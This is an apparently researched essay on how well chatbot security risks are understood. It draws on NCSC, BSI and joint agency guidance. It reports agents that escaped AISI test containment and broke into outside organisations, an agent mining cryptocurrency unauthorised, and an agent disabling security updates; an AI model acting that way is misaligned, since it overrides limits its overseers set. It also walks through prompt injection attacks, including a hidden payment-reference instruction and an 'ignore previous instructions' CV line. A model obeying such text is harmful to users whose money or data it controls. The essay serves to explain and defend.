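# How well the security risks of human-sounding chatbots are understood

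## The 2023 warning and what it would mean to understand the risks

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A chatbot is a conversational system that combines an LLM with other software and data. OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots familiar in late 2022, and companies soon began to put them into search engines, customer service and banking apps. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so anyone who can get text in front of it has some chance of steering it. In August 2023, a British government agency published its doubts about how well anyone understands the resulting security problems, and the question has been open since.

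### Two blog posts and a news report

On 30 August 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises Britain on cyber security, published two blog posts about LLMs. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that the global technology community "doesn't yet fully understand" what LLMs can do, where they are weak and, crucially, where they are open to attack. He compared the state of knowledge to software "in beta", which is released for testing before its developers consider it finished.

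David C also wrote of a "blind spot" that went beyond a shortage of known bugs. On this account, specialists lacked a settled idea of what kind of thing they had to secure. A few years earlier, people had thought of machine intelligence as either machine learning, which was good at jobs like spotting a cat in a photograph, or artificial general intelligence, which nobody had built but everybody expected to recognise on sight. LLMs fit neither description, and David C suggested thinking of them as a "third entity".

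In the Reuters article *British officials say AI chatbots could carry cyber risks*, Satter (2023) reported that experts "had not yet got to grips" with the potential security problems of algorithms that generate "human-sounding" interactions. Neither phrase occurs in the NCSC's posts. In the companion post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R mentions "incredibly human-like responses" only to explain what ChatGPT and its rivals are. None of the attacks described later in that post depends on the responses seeming human.

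"Got to grips" is also vaguer than what the NCSC wrote. Getting to grips with a problem can mean understanding it or bringing it under control, and David C had addressed the two separately. He said that the community did not fully understand LLMs, and that no "surefire mitigations" existed for one particular attack on them. City A.M.'s *UK cybersecurity centre issues warning over use of AI chatbots* quoted the sentence about understanding directly, while The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* led with the flaw, which would have left its readers thinking that the experts knew very well what was wrong.

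On the NCSC's site, David C hopes that organisations would not fully trust a beta product "yet". Satter and The Record both quoted the line without "yet". The Record also printed a shorter version of the post's main example, so the reporters may have worked from an earlier text. The omission matters a little, because "yet" implies that trust might come with time.

David C was not consistent on that point and Martin R differed again, so between them they took three positions in a single day. The first was that research was helping to fill gaps in knowledge. The second was that the main weakness "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology", in which case more research would explain it but not fix it. The third was that the established fundamentals of cyber security still applied. Most of Martin R's practical advice concerned ordinary software failures, such as the malicious package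 that someone uploaded to a public code repository in December 2022 under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit. The NCSC has never dropped any of the three positions, although by December 2025 David C leaned heavily towards the second in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

### How a chatbot works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, building the reply one token at a time.

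The probabilities come from training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), illustrates the usual sequence with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of raw internet text, most of it low quality. Next, they train it on a much smaller set of good answers. People then compare alternative replies, a separate model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the developers adjust the LLM until its replies score well. These later stages produce much of a chatbot's conversational manner, as well as its readiness to follow instructions in a piece of text.

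The prompt is all the text that goes into the LLM, and the user types only part of it. In a bank's chatbot, the prompt might open with the developer's instructions to answer questions about the account, be polite and give no tax advice. It might then include the earlier turns of the conversation, the customer's latest question and any records the software has looked up to answer it. The software joins these parts into one text, with special markers to show where each part begins and what role it has. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the model has only learned in training to give them some weight.

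Researchers can test how much weight a model gives to the style of a text and how much to the markers that label its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) did this by looking inside models for traces of "who is speaking". Ordinary chat data can't separate the two influences, because text between user markers also reads like a user's question. The researchers therefore placed neutral web text between different markers and trained detectors to recognise only the marker from the model's internal state. They then applied the detectors to text whose style and marker disagreed, and found that style dominated. A passage that reads like a user's request registers inside the model as a user's request, even if the marker labels it as something a tool fetched.

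An LLM by itself can only produce text. To let it do more, developers list the available tools in the prompt and specify a format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. NIST's diagram of a typical company system shows an LLM that receives text from documents, databases and the web, and can write email or trigger other services through outside applications. An LLM that can act through tools with little human intervention is an agent. Agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying LLM, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued this guidance jointly with the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), the NCSC and three other bodies.

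The damage a successful attack can do depends largely on the tools the chatbot can use. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* rated the chance of harm as "pretty low" for a chatbot operating on its own but significant once developers build an LLM on top of their existing applications.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM application do something its developer or user did not intend. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chatbot. Martin R's example was MathGPT, a service that turned questions in plain English into code and ran the code to get the answer. A security researcher realized that it would do this with any input, got into the system hosting the model, and extracted a secret key before telling the operators about the flaw.

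In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a file and waits for the chatbot to process them, without interacting with the chatbot directly. The term was in use six months before the NCSC's posts and appears in the title of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one of that paper's experiments, an instruction buried in the middle of a full Wikipedia article led a search assistant that processed the article to another instruction planted elsewhere. Other instructions were written in Base64, which makes text look like a random string of letters and digits, and still worked after the model decoded them.

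Martin R defined prompt injection as something "a user" does. That definition covers MathGPT but not the Wikipedia article or the example David C published the same day, in which the user is the victim. The NCSC's later definition covers these cases, but the narrower one had already shaped how people pictured the attack.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules that its maker trained into it, for instance by coaxing it to explain identity theft. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, distinguishes the two in a passage reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* on the blog maxime.sh. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somebody else. A person who talks a model into misbehaving directly, without combining texts this way, is jailbreaking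 it. A jailbreak breaks the maker's rules and gives the person typing what they wanted, while a prompt injection usually harms a third party.

People often use these terms more loosely. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST classifies jailbreaking as one kind of "direct prompting attack", alongside other things a user might type, and Popular Science presented jailbreak commands as a way of carrying out prompt injection. Because of this confusion, a company that reports how many prompt injections it has blocked may be counting jailbreak attempts by curious teenagers along with attacks by thieves. A model that resists jailbreaking, for example by refusing to explain identity theft, may still follow an injected instruction to forward a customer's email to a stranger.

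Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training the model. They collect text from the open internet, and an attacker who controls some of it can try to change how the finished model behaves. Martin R cited work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues indicating that this is feasible even for extremely large models and even if the attacker can reach only a very small part of the training data. Both poisoning and indirect prompt injection can start with planting text on a web page. Poisoning alters the model for everyone who uses it, and deleting the page after training does not undo the change, whereas injection affects only the conversations in which the software fetches the page.

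### The bank example

The one worked case in David C's post is still the clearest illustration of the problem. A bank gives its customers an assistant that can answer questions about their money and carry out instructions. An attacker wants to use the assistant to rob a customer.

1. The attacker sends the customer a transaction request and hides an instruction to the assistant in the reference, the short line in which people normally write "rent" or "pizza". The bank's systems accept the reference as a label. They have never needed to trust it, because until now only people and accounting software made use of it and a strange label did no harm.

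2. The customer opens the app and asks whether they are spending more this month. The bank has checked who they are, and it is right to trust that the question comes from the account holder.

3. To answer, the software fetches the recent transactions and adds them to the prompt. Here trust goes astray. The list comes from the bank's own database, so the software handles it as the bank's own data, although a stranger wrote one line of it.

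4. The LLM processes the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the attacker's line as one text. Nothing in the calculation of the next token reserves authority for the bank or the customer. If the attacker has worded the line well, the most probable continuation is a request to the payment tool.

5. The payment system receives a properly formed request from the bank's own assistant, in the session of a customer who has logged in. It takes the request to be the customer's wish and sends the money.

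Security specialists call a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy" because someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. Each check works as designed. The bank verifies the customer, the database returns accurate records, and the payment system accepts requests only from an approved source, but none of these checks establishes who wrote the words that led to the payment.

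Satter wrote for Reuters that the chatbot might make an unauthorised transaction "if a hacker structured their query just right". That describes a direct injection, in which the hacker types the query, and it makes the problem sound easier to solve than it is. A bank can use a password to keep strangers out of a customer's session, but it cannot reasonably stop them from sending the customer money, and the payment description could contain instructions to the chatbot.

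In 2023 this was a thought experiment, but a laboratory version now exists in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks on which researchers test agents. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces one run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with no added defence. The user asked about an old transaction, a New Year's gift. The records contained an instruction to send money to an unknown account and to name the user's music service in the payment. The model sent 10.99 with "Spotify Premium" as the subject, leaking private information through the same kind of field that had carried the instruction. It then correctly told the user that the gift had been 200 dollars, so a customer would have seen no sign of trouble. One run on a small model shows that the mechanism works as David C described, but not how often a bank's real assistant would follow such an instruction.

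*Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, by the security company Blue41, describes a test on a live product. Testers put crafted text in the description of a two-cent transfer to an account, then had the account holder ask the bank's assistant for recent transactions. The assistant responded with a phishing message inside the bank's own app, asking the user to log in again as if the request came from the bank. Apart from the two cents, no money moved. The bank's prompt injection filters missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data when read in isolation. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents and has an interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but it also reports that the bank's fixes closed the hole.

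A third attack took the same route but exploited a different weakness. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how researchers attacked their own bank's chatbot through a payment reference and could take over a customer's session once the customer asked for the month's transactions. They used cross-site scripting, a decades-old type of web flaw in which a page runs code supplied by an outsider. The bank fixed that quickly too. The two attacks on real banks would look much alike to a customer, but web developers have known for years how to prevent cross-site scripting.

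David C had advised against letting a beta product take part in customers' transactions, and had told organisations more generally to build a system only if they could accept the worst thing its LLM had permission to do. Banks have since moved closer to the arrangement in the example. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reported that Lloyds had 7,000 staff test an assistant that can plan and execute a payment. In March 2026 Starling, a British app-based bank, gave personal customers an assistant that organises bill payments, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). Whether that is reckless depends on what the banks have learned since the warning and what limits they have put on the assistants.

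### Five questions

David C offered a standard of comparison almost in passing. The technical community, he wrote, generally understands "classical attacks on services and how to solve them", and his example was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database executes them. It had become well known and much rarer. To understand an attack, by that standard, includes knowing what to do about it. That is a demanding use of the word, and it runs together several things that people can know or not know separately:

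1. Do researchers know why the attacks work?
2. Has anyone listed all the kinds of attack?
3. Does anyone know how often attacks happen?
4. Can anyone measure how well a system resists them?
5. Is there a remedy?

A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. Doctors can know what causes a disease without having a cure, and they used effective drugs long before anyone could explain how the drugs worked. Similarly, a developer who knows why prompt injection works may not know whether anyone is trying it on their product this week.

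The 2023 posts offer a starting point for each question. David C offered a tentative cause, writing that research "is suggesting" that an LLM cannot inherently distinguish an instruction from the data that goes with it. He expected the list of attacks to grow and unforeseen weaknesses to emerge.

There was almost no information about how often attacks occurred. Martin R mentioned that people had published hundreds of examples, but these were demonstrations. David C mentioned that early developers had seen attempts. The Record quoted one of those developers, the software company Honeycomb, which confirmed that people were already trying prompt injection on its system, in some cases to extract customer information. Honeycomb responded by keeping its LLM away from user data and internal systems.

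David C thought testers might have to borrow from social engineering, or talking people into things, and try to convince models to disregard their instructions. This method can find failures but can't measure how many remain. The two authors agreed that some techniques make attacks harder but none is failsafe.

Any answer also has to specify whose understanding it means. Satter wrote of "experts" and David C of the whole technology community, which can differ widely in what they understand. A researcher who studies the internal states of models, an official who drafts guidance and a web developer with a deadline may hold very different beliefs about the same attack. Research does little for a bank whose developers have not read it. David C wrote in a December 2025 post that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well, more than three years after the term appeared.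 Employers were in no better position in 2023. A longer version of the Reuters story on Global News cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which a tenth of respondents said that their bosses explicitly banned outside AI tools and a quarter did not know whether their company allowed them.

All five questions concern attacks on chatbots, or attacks through chatbots on the people and systems behind them. The use of AI to attack other systems is a separate subject with its own evidence. That subject includes the persuasive scam emails that criminals were already generating in 2023 and the AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure that the NCSC, in its *Cyber chief* announcement, expects within two years. It also includes the 2026 cases, described in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, in which AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into outside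 companies. If a line in a payment reference makes a bank's assistant act against its own customer, that is an attack through a chatbot, regardless of who wrote the line or whether they used AI to write it.

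## The view that the risks are not yet well understood

David C wrote in 2023 that the technology community did not fully understand LLMs, referring to LLMs in general. National cyber authorities made similar admissions in 2026, but nearly all of these concern agents. The authorities write with far more confidence about how chatbots fail, even though a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that approves invoices may run on the same model.

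The fullest of these documents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published it on 1 May 2026 with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the cyber authorities of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Most of it is a conventional security manual, with invented scenarios and long lists of recommended controls. The main admissions come near the end, in an appeal to researchers and security practitioners for help.

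### The gaps that six agencies list

Security teams rely on threat intelligence, organised knowledge of who attacks what and how. The agencies describe threat intelligence for agents as "still evolving". They say the best-known threat taxonomies, from the software security foundation OWASP and the US research organisation MITRE, focus on weaknesses of LLMs, while industry reports mostly cover people misusing AI platforms. An attack that works only on agents might therefore be missing from both.

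This admission is weaker than it looks, because the agencies' own reading list includes a 2026 OWASP taxonomy made specifically for agents. Earlier in the document, they also recommend OWASP and MITRE as sources of up-to-date taxonomies for agentic systems. Perhaps different people wrote the two passages and nobody reconciled them. The agencies never explain what the 2026 taxonomy leaves out.

The agencies' statement about testing is harder to discount. They write that many methods for evaluating the security of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and capture only part of the conditions of real use. They say the resulting gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of security than a buyer might assume. An agent may refuse a malicious instruction in a test but follow it when someone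 rephrases it. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, in which case even a realistic test could mislead.

The agencies also doubt the usual way of reviewing a system, which is to inspect its components one at a time. They argue that in an agent, the risk often comes from interactions between the model, tools, data and people, so the combination may be dangerous even if every component passes inspection. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which analysts start from the losses they want to avoid and work back to the actions that could cause them. Rules that organisations wrote for human staff also do not always transfer to agents.

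The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. But they note at the start of the document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, supporting "mission-critical capabilities". So at least some organisations were already using agents well beyond these limits when the advice was published.

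Under a stricter rule in an appendix, organisations should build in only components that the owner "fully understands", including any outside effects the component may trigger. Hardly any LLM would qualify if the rule were applied literally. The agencies can't have meant it that way, because the rest of the document explains how to deploy LLMs.

### Why tools reopen the question

A person usually reads a plain chatbot's text before anything happens, which is a safeguard that nobody had to design. The reader may be fooled, as the phishing message in Blue41's bank test showed, but the attacker still needs a reader. Once developers connect the model to tools, the surrounding software can act on the output before anyone reads it.

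Tools also add inputs, since any web page, file or database record that an agent fetches may contain instructions. The tools themselves can also be malicious. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, and the agencies note that models select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can write a description that makes a malicious tool more likely to be chosen. Attackers can also publish a tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's and wait for an agent to load it.

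Agents are also hard to test because they can take many steps. If an agent has ten tools and makes five tool calls to finish a task, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences of calls, even before counting differences in what the calls contain. A tester can try only a small share of them. Small error rates also build up. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task of twenty steps would include at least one error about 18 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and real errors are not independent, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake or build on it. The agencies describe the worse outcome, in which one agent outputs something false, the next treats it as true, and the error spreads through the whole system.

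The same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, partly because the software picks tokens partly at random and partly because the material around the prompt changes. Developers also tend to give agents a goal without specifying how to reach it. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible disables security updates because they require reboots, with no attacker involved. An attacker who gets text into the prompt adds instructions to a system whose normal behaviour its owners already find hard to predict.

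After an incident, investigators would normally check the logs. An agent's logs can be enormous because they record long chains of generated reasoning and the context for each step, much of it repetitive. Some tools act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors, and if several agents shared the task, the record may be split among them. The agencies point out that this makes it difficult to explain an outcome or assign responsibility for it. Some successful attacks will therefore probably never appear in incident statistics.

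### The procurement agent

In the agencies' most detailed scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that had seemed low risk, and gains the use of all the agent's permissions through it. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments that the attacker could not have touched directly, and no alert goes off. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the bank example, but the agent has more permissions. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing its usual work under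 its own identity, which delays discovery.

The risks in this case seem to be understood already. Overbroad permissions, one-time reviews and weak security at a supplier are all familiar failures. A thief with a procurement officer's password would leave logs that look just as innocent. The agent makes matters worse because wording alone can redirect it, and because no colleague is there to notice an odd request and call to check. Researchers knew about both problems before 2026.

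So the scenario is weak evidence that the causes are poorly understood. The difficulty was noticing in advance that a minor tool, an agent with wide access and several other agents that trusted it could together be used to steal money. In a company with hundreds of such combinations, a security team can know how each part can fail without knowing which combination to worry about.

In another, simpler scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover the whole file system. The attack needs no hidden text, and an administrator could have prevented the deletion by withholding permission to alter the logs. This kind of failure is largely understood, but not all agent failures are like it.

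### The NCSC from May to November

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), introducing the joint guidance on its website, wrote that agents bring risks that "differ" from those of traditional software or generative AI. The NCSC had also signed the guidance, but the summary it published for British readers two weeks later, on 15 May, was calmer. In the text of *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) that New Business reprinted, the NCSC wrote that many of the risks "are not new" and named access control, supply chains and monitoring among them. Both statements can be true, since the NCSC said the difference was that autonomy and complexity make an agent's behaviour "harder to predict, test and govern".

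The post also included a rule that readers should not deploy an agent whose actions they cannot "understand, monitor or contain". Read strictly, the rule requires an organisation to be able to do all three, yet by the post's own account an agent's course of action is hard to explain. Read more loosely, it allows an organisation to make up for not understanding an agent by containing it. The NCSC's later advice is closer to the looser reading.

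The NCSC had new reasons for concern over the summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation on 28 July, and found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reported 19 instances across 10 test runs. The most serious was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also escaped test conditions and broken into outside organisations.

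When the NCSC responded on 4 August, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the incidents a "serious reminder" of the risks and said that detecting trouble afterwards would not be enough, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. In the same statement he said that established cyber security fundamentals remained essential, and he did not say that experts did not know what to do.

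Nobody had injected a prompt in these incidents, so they reveal no new way to attack a chatbot. They are also a poor guide to how an ordinary company's agent behaves, because AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. But they do suggest that agents' behaviour is hard to predict, since AISI's staff test models for a living and still had to discover from the network traffic what their agents had been doing.

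On 20 August the NCSC published interim practical advice. Turner reported in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency expects effective practices to change as the technology matures and the evidence develops, and that formal guidance will supersede the advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* added a warning not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, because these can be bypassed or may be too weak for high-risk settings.

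Much of the August advice reads like instructions for handling an experiment. Organisations might at first run agents during office hours, when people can watch them, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. An agent should always operate in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits what it can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from no limits to a locally hosted model with no outside connection. An agent could still find and exploit a flaw in the sandbox, so people must be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting the agent off from the network and the model as well as stopping the program.

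Turner describes how an agent can depart from its instructions without anyone attacking it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. During a long task, the software may compress earlier text to make room, and a prohibition that the developer wrote at the start can be lost. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but it tells organisations never to rely on prompting without technical controls. The agency understands this failure, but it can't tell a developer how often to repeat the instruction or how likely the agent is to obey it.

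In September, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported that Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wanted more research into how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. His post, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, is about using agents to defend networks. Before an agent blocks a connection, the defender needs to know that nothing important uses it, and Chismon's examples include showing conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The missing knowledge there is mostly about the organisation's own systems, and a company could lack it even if it had no LLMs. His call for research is therefore only a limited challenge to the May guidance, which tells organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks.

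In October, the government was still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that it would "now develop" ways to contain such incidents and support the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). The government's reason, reported in Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, was that these incidents could move faster and spread wider than existing emergency arrangements allow for. Further NCSC advice on agents, issued on 24 November, dealt with criminals who use them to attack networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The formal guidance promised in August does not seem to have appeared by then.

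### What Irish public bodies know

The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's cyber authority, NCSC-IE, covers organisations that use these systems. It draws on a literature review, a survey of public bodies and interviews with some of the people responsible. Most of the bodies that responded had some policies and basic controls, but few had any monitoring specific to AI. Respondents also had trouble finding staff with the right skills. Most still planned to expand their use of AI within a year, and a significant number were considering agents.

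NCSC-IE calls this low maturity, which is different from a gap in the science. Respondents most wanted help such as guidance, training and a checklist of baseline controls, which can be written only if someone already knows what belongs on it. The finding supports the view that the risks are poorly understood only if that means poorly understood by the people running the systems. Their understanding may well be what matters to a citizen whose tax records are in one of those systems.

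The assessment also notes that an AI system's behaviour can change after deployment, as suppliers update the model and new data comes in. New vulnerabilities can therefore emerge in a system that was sound when it was tested, which is a problem for experts too. NCSC-IE cites Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended in 2023 after it gave harmful responses about dieting. The responses began after a move to generative AI, and NCSC-IE attributes them to insufficient testing after the update. Nobody had attacked Tessa, but a security test can go out of date in the same way.

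NCSC-IE describes agents as an "emerging" area of risk and says that its list of threats is not exhaustive. In one of its cases, which resembles AISI's, the developers of a system called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem reported in 2025 that an agent had started mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. Odd network activity again revealed what the agent was doing. NCSC-IE's invented scenario about agents in a tax office is less novel. A criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates the agents, then uses them to issue fraudulent refunds and switch off the warnings. As with the procurement agent, the agents increase the damage, but the criminal gets in through an ordinary software vulnerability.

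### Prudence or ignorance

The six agencies' advice to keep agents away from sensitive work doesn't show whether the risks are well understood. The agencies would have given the same advice if nobody understood how agents fail, or if everybody understood it but nobody could prevent it. Electricians, for example, understand mains current very well and still tell people to keep their fingers out of the socket.

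Agencies also have an incentive to be cautious. An agency will get some of the blame if a hospital follows its advice, deploys an agent and loses its patient records, but hardly anyone will notice what the hospital misses by putting off a useful agent for a year.

Statements that could turn out to be false are better evidence. The six agencies' "nearly impossible" claim about validation is one, since a test whose results reliably carried over from the laboratory to everyday use would refute it. The NCSC's decision to call its August advice interim is also some evidence, because an agency that expected its advice to last would have no reason to promise a replacement. Neither is conclusive. The six agencies offer no experiment or figure alongside their claim, and it appears in a passage calling for more research, where authors have a reason to describe the gaps as large.

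In early 2026 the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also issued a request for information on securing AI agents. The request is weak evidence that the risks are not yet well understood, because governments often consult before they write guidance, and officials may already know most of the answer.

On balance, the documents show that some of the risks of agents are not yet well understood. The agencies can explain individual failures in detail, but they say they cannot reliably validate an agent's security before deployment, and they suspect that the published lists of attacks are missing some kinds.

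Much less of this applies to plain chatbots. The NCSC's May post calls prompt injection and jailbreaking "known LLM risks" that agents inherit. NCSC-IE states as fact that models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process. David C had written only that research "is suggesting" something similar. NCSC-IE may be firmer partly because it was writing for managers, who have little use for lengthy qualifications. Still, none of the 2026 documents treats the basic weakness of a chatbot as poorly understood.

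One gap remains, because specialists may know that an injected instruction can succeed but be unable to tell, by examining a particular model, whether a given instruction will. In the May post, the NCSC calls the workings of advanced models without tools "notoriously difficult to interpret".

Somebody who thinks the risks are poorly understood could reply that the distinction matters less in practice as companies keep adding tools to their chatbots. That reply is fair, and it applies to the 2023 warning itself, since the assistant in David C's bank example could send money, which makes it close to what the agencies now call an agent. Handling a customer's payments does not seem like a low-risk and non-sensitive task, so a bank that followed the joint guidance would not let an agent do it. Starling launched its payment assistant before the guidance came out.

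## The view that the main weakness is understood and cannot be removed

By December 2025, David C no longer wrote of a blind spot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December, David C explained in a few paragraphs why prompt injection works. He then argued that the same explanation gives developers reason to doubt that anyone will ever stop it completely. The argument has five steps:

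1. An LLM does one thing, which is to predict the next token from the text so far.
2. Nothing in that calculation distinguishes instructions from data.
3. Engineers fixed older attacks of this kind by enforcing exactly that distinction.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.
5. Organisations must manage it as a residual risk, one that remains after all the safeguards are in place. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

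David C's confidence in the conclusion varies. He calls it "very possible" at one point and gives it a "good chance" at another, but he tells security teams without qualification that no product can fully mitigate the attack. That is good advice for anyone considering buying a security product. His argument supports only the more cautious statements, though, and it depends heavily on the comparison with databases.

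### The database and the CV

SQL is the language in which software sends commands to most databases. Suppose a recruitment site lets candidates look up their applications by typing in an email address. A careless developer has the software paste whatever they type straight into a command:

```
SELECT * FROM applications WHERE email = '[typed text]'
```

Someone who types `ann@example.com` gets Ann's application. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, and the database receives this:

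```
SELECT * FROM applications WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the email address early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition and the attacker gets everybody's application.

The fix is a parameterised query, which has a gap where the address belongs:

```
SELECT * FROM applications WHERE email = ?
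```

The database works out the structure of this command without the typed text, which the software supplies separately as a value for the gap. It then looks for an applicant whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This defence works even if nobody recognises the attack, so attackers gain nothing by being more inventive.

In David C's own example, also from recruitment, a company's software tells an LLM to score whether a CV meets the company's requirements, then adds a candidate's CV to the prompt. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, the candidate has got data treated as an instruction, as the attacker did with the quotation mark.

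The developer might try to copy the database fix by putting the CV between tags and telling the model that everything inside them is a document to assess. David C says that marking data this way can make injection harder. But the tags are only more tokens, like the markers in any prompt, and the model has no earlier stage at which its task is fixed. Some designs settle the plan before any untrusted text arrives, but they do so in the software around the model.

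A prompt injection also needs no special characters. SQL gives special meanings to a few characters, such as the quotation mark, so a developer can at least look out for them. A candidate can phrase the hidden line as a polite request or a note from the head of personnel, or write it in Portuguese. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers have infinitely many ways to rephrase them.

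The example has another difficulty he doesn't mention, which is that the CV is supposed to influence the score. A claim of ten years' experience as a nurse should raise it, and if the claim is false, most people would call it a lie, not an injection. But a hidden line saying that an independent panel has already rated the candidate outstanding also contains no instruction, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would let it through. Some of what people call prompt injection may be ordinary deception, which a complete technical fix would leave in place.

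### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C suggests that developers treat the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection. The bank assistant described earlier was a confused deputy because a stranger got it to use the customer's privileges. In older software, developers can usually fix this. If a program deletes files on request, for example, they can make it check whether the person asking is allowed to delete that file.

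The weakness is inherent because an LLM has no reliable way to tell whose wishes the text in its prompt expresses. David C concludes that designers should assume a successful attacker can use every tool the model can reach, as if the company had given the attacker direct access. Most of his practical advice is about limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model.

David C also uses the history of SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. Developers had a complete fix for SQL injection but were slow to adopt it. Companies are now adding LLMs to most of their applications without such a fix, and he fears a similar wave of breaches.

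### How the idea hardened

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and links to a post Willison published on 12 September of that year, along with one by the company Preamble. According to David C, people first reported prompt injection as a way to execute commands, and only later saw that the problem was more fundamental.

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in a report that became *Not what you've signed up for*. CISPA, a German information security research centre whose researchers took part, says the group disclosed the weaknesses to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, but that the weaknesses had been too complex to fix fully.

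Germany's national cyber authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issued a warning on 18 July. The English version, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), calls the weakness "intrinsic" in its subtitle. According to a set of university slides by Dominicus, *Indirect prompt injections in KI-basierten Apps*, the agency reasons that people use text both to pass on information and to give orders, and that LLMs carry this ambiguity into computing. In the agency's view, such attacks are difficult in principle to prevent because the weakness is intrinsic to the current technology.

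BSI had therefore made the core of David C's argument more than two years before he did. It was also firmer than Britain's NCSC, which wrote six weeks after the German warning that prompt injection "may simply be" an inherent issue.

These early authorities were not independent of one another. Endres, one of the researchers, says in his own slides that BSI based its warning on his group's work, and that OWASP also drew on it when ranking prompt injection first among threats to LLMs. He adds that Greshake was on the team that wrote the OWASP list. A reader who finds the same claim in a paper, a government warning and an industry list may therefore be counting one group's judgment three times. This overlap matters more for the judgment that the weakness is serious than for the explanation of it, which anyone who knows how LLMs work can check.

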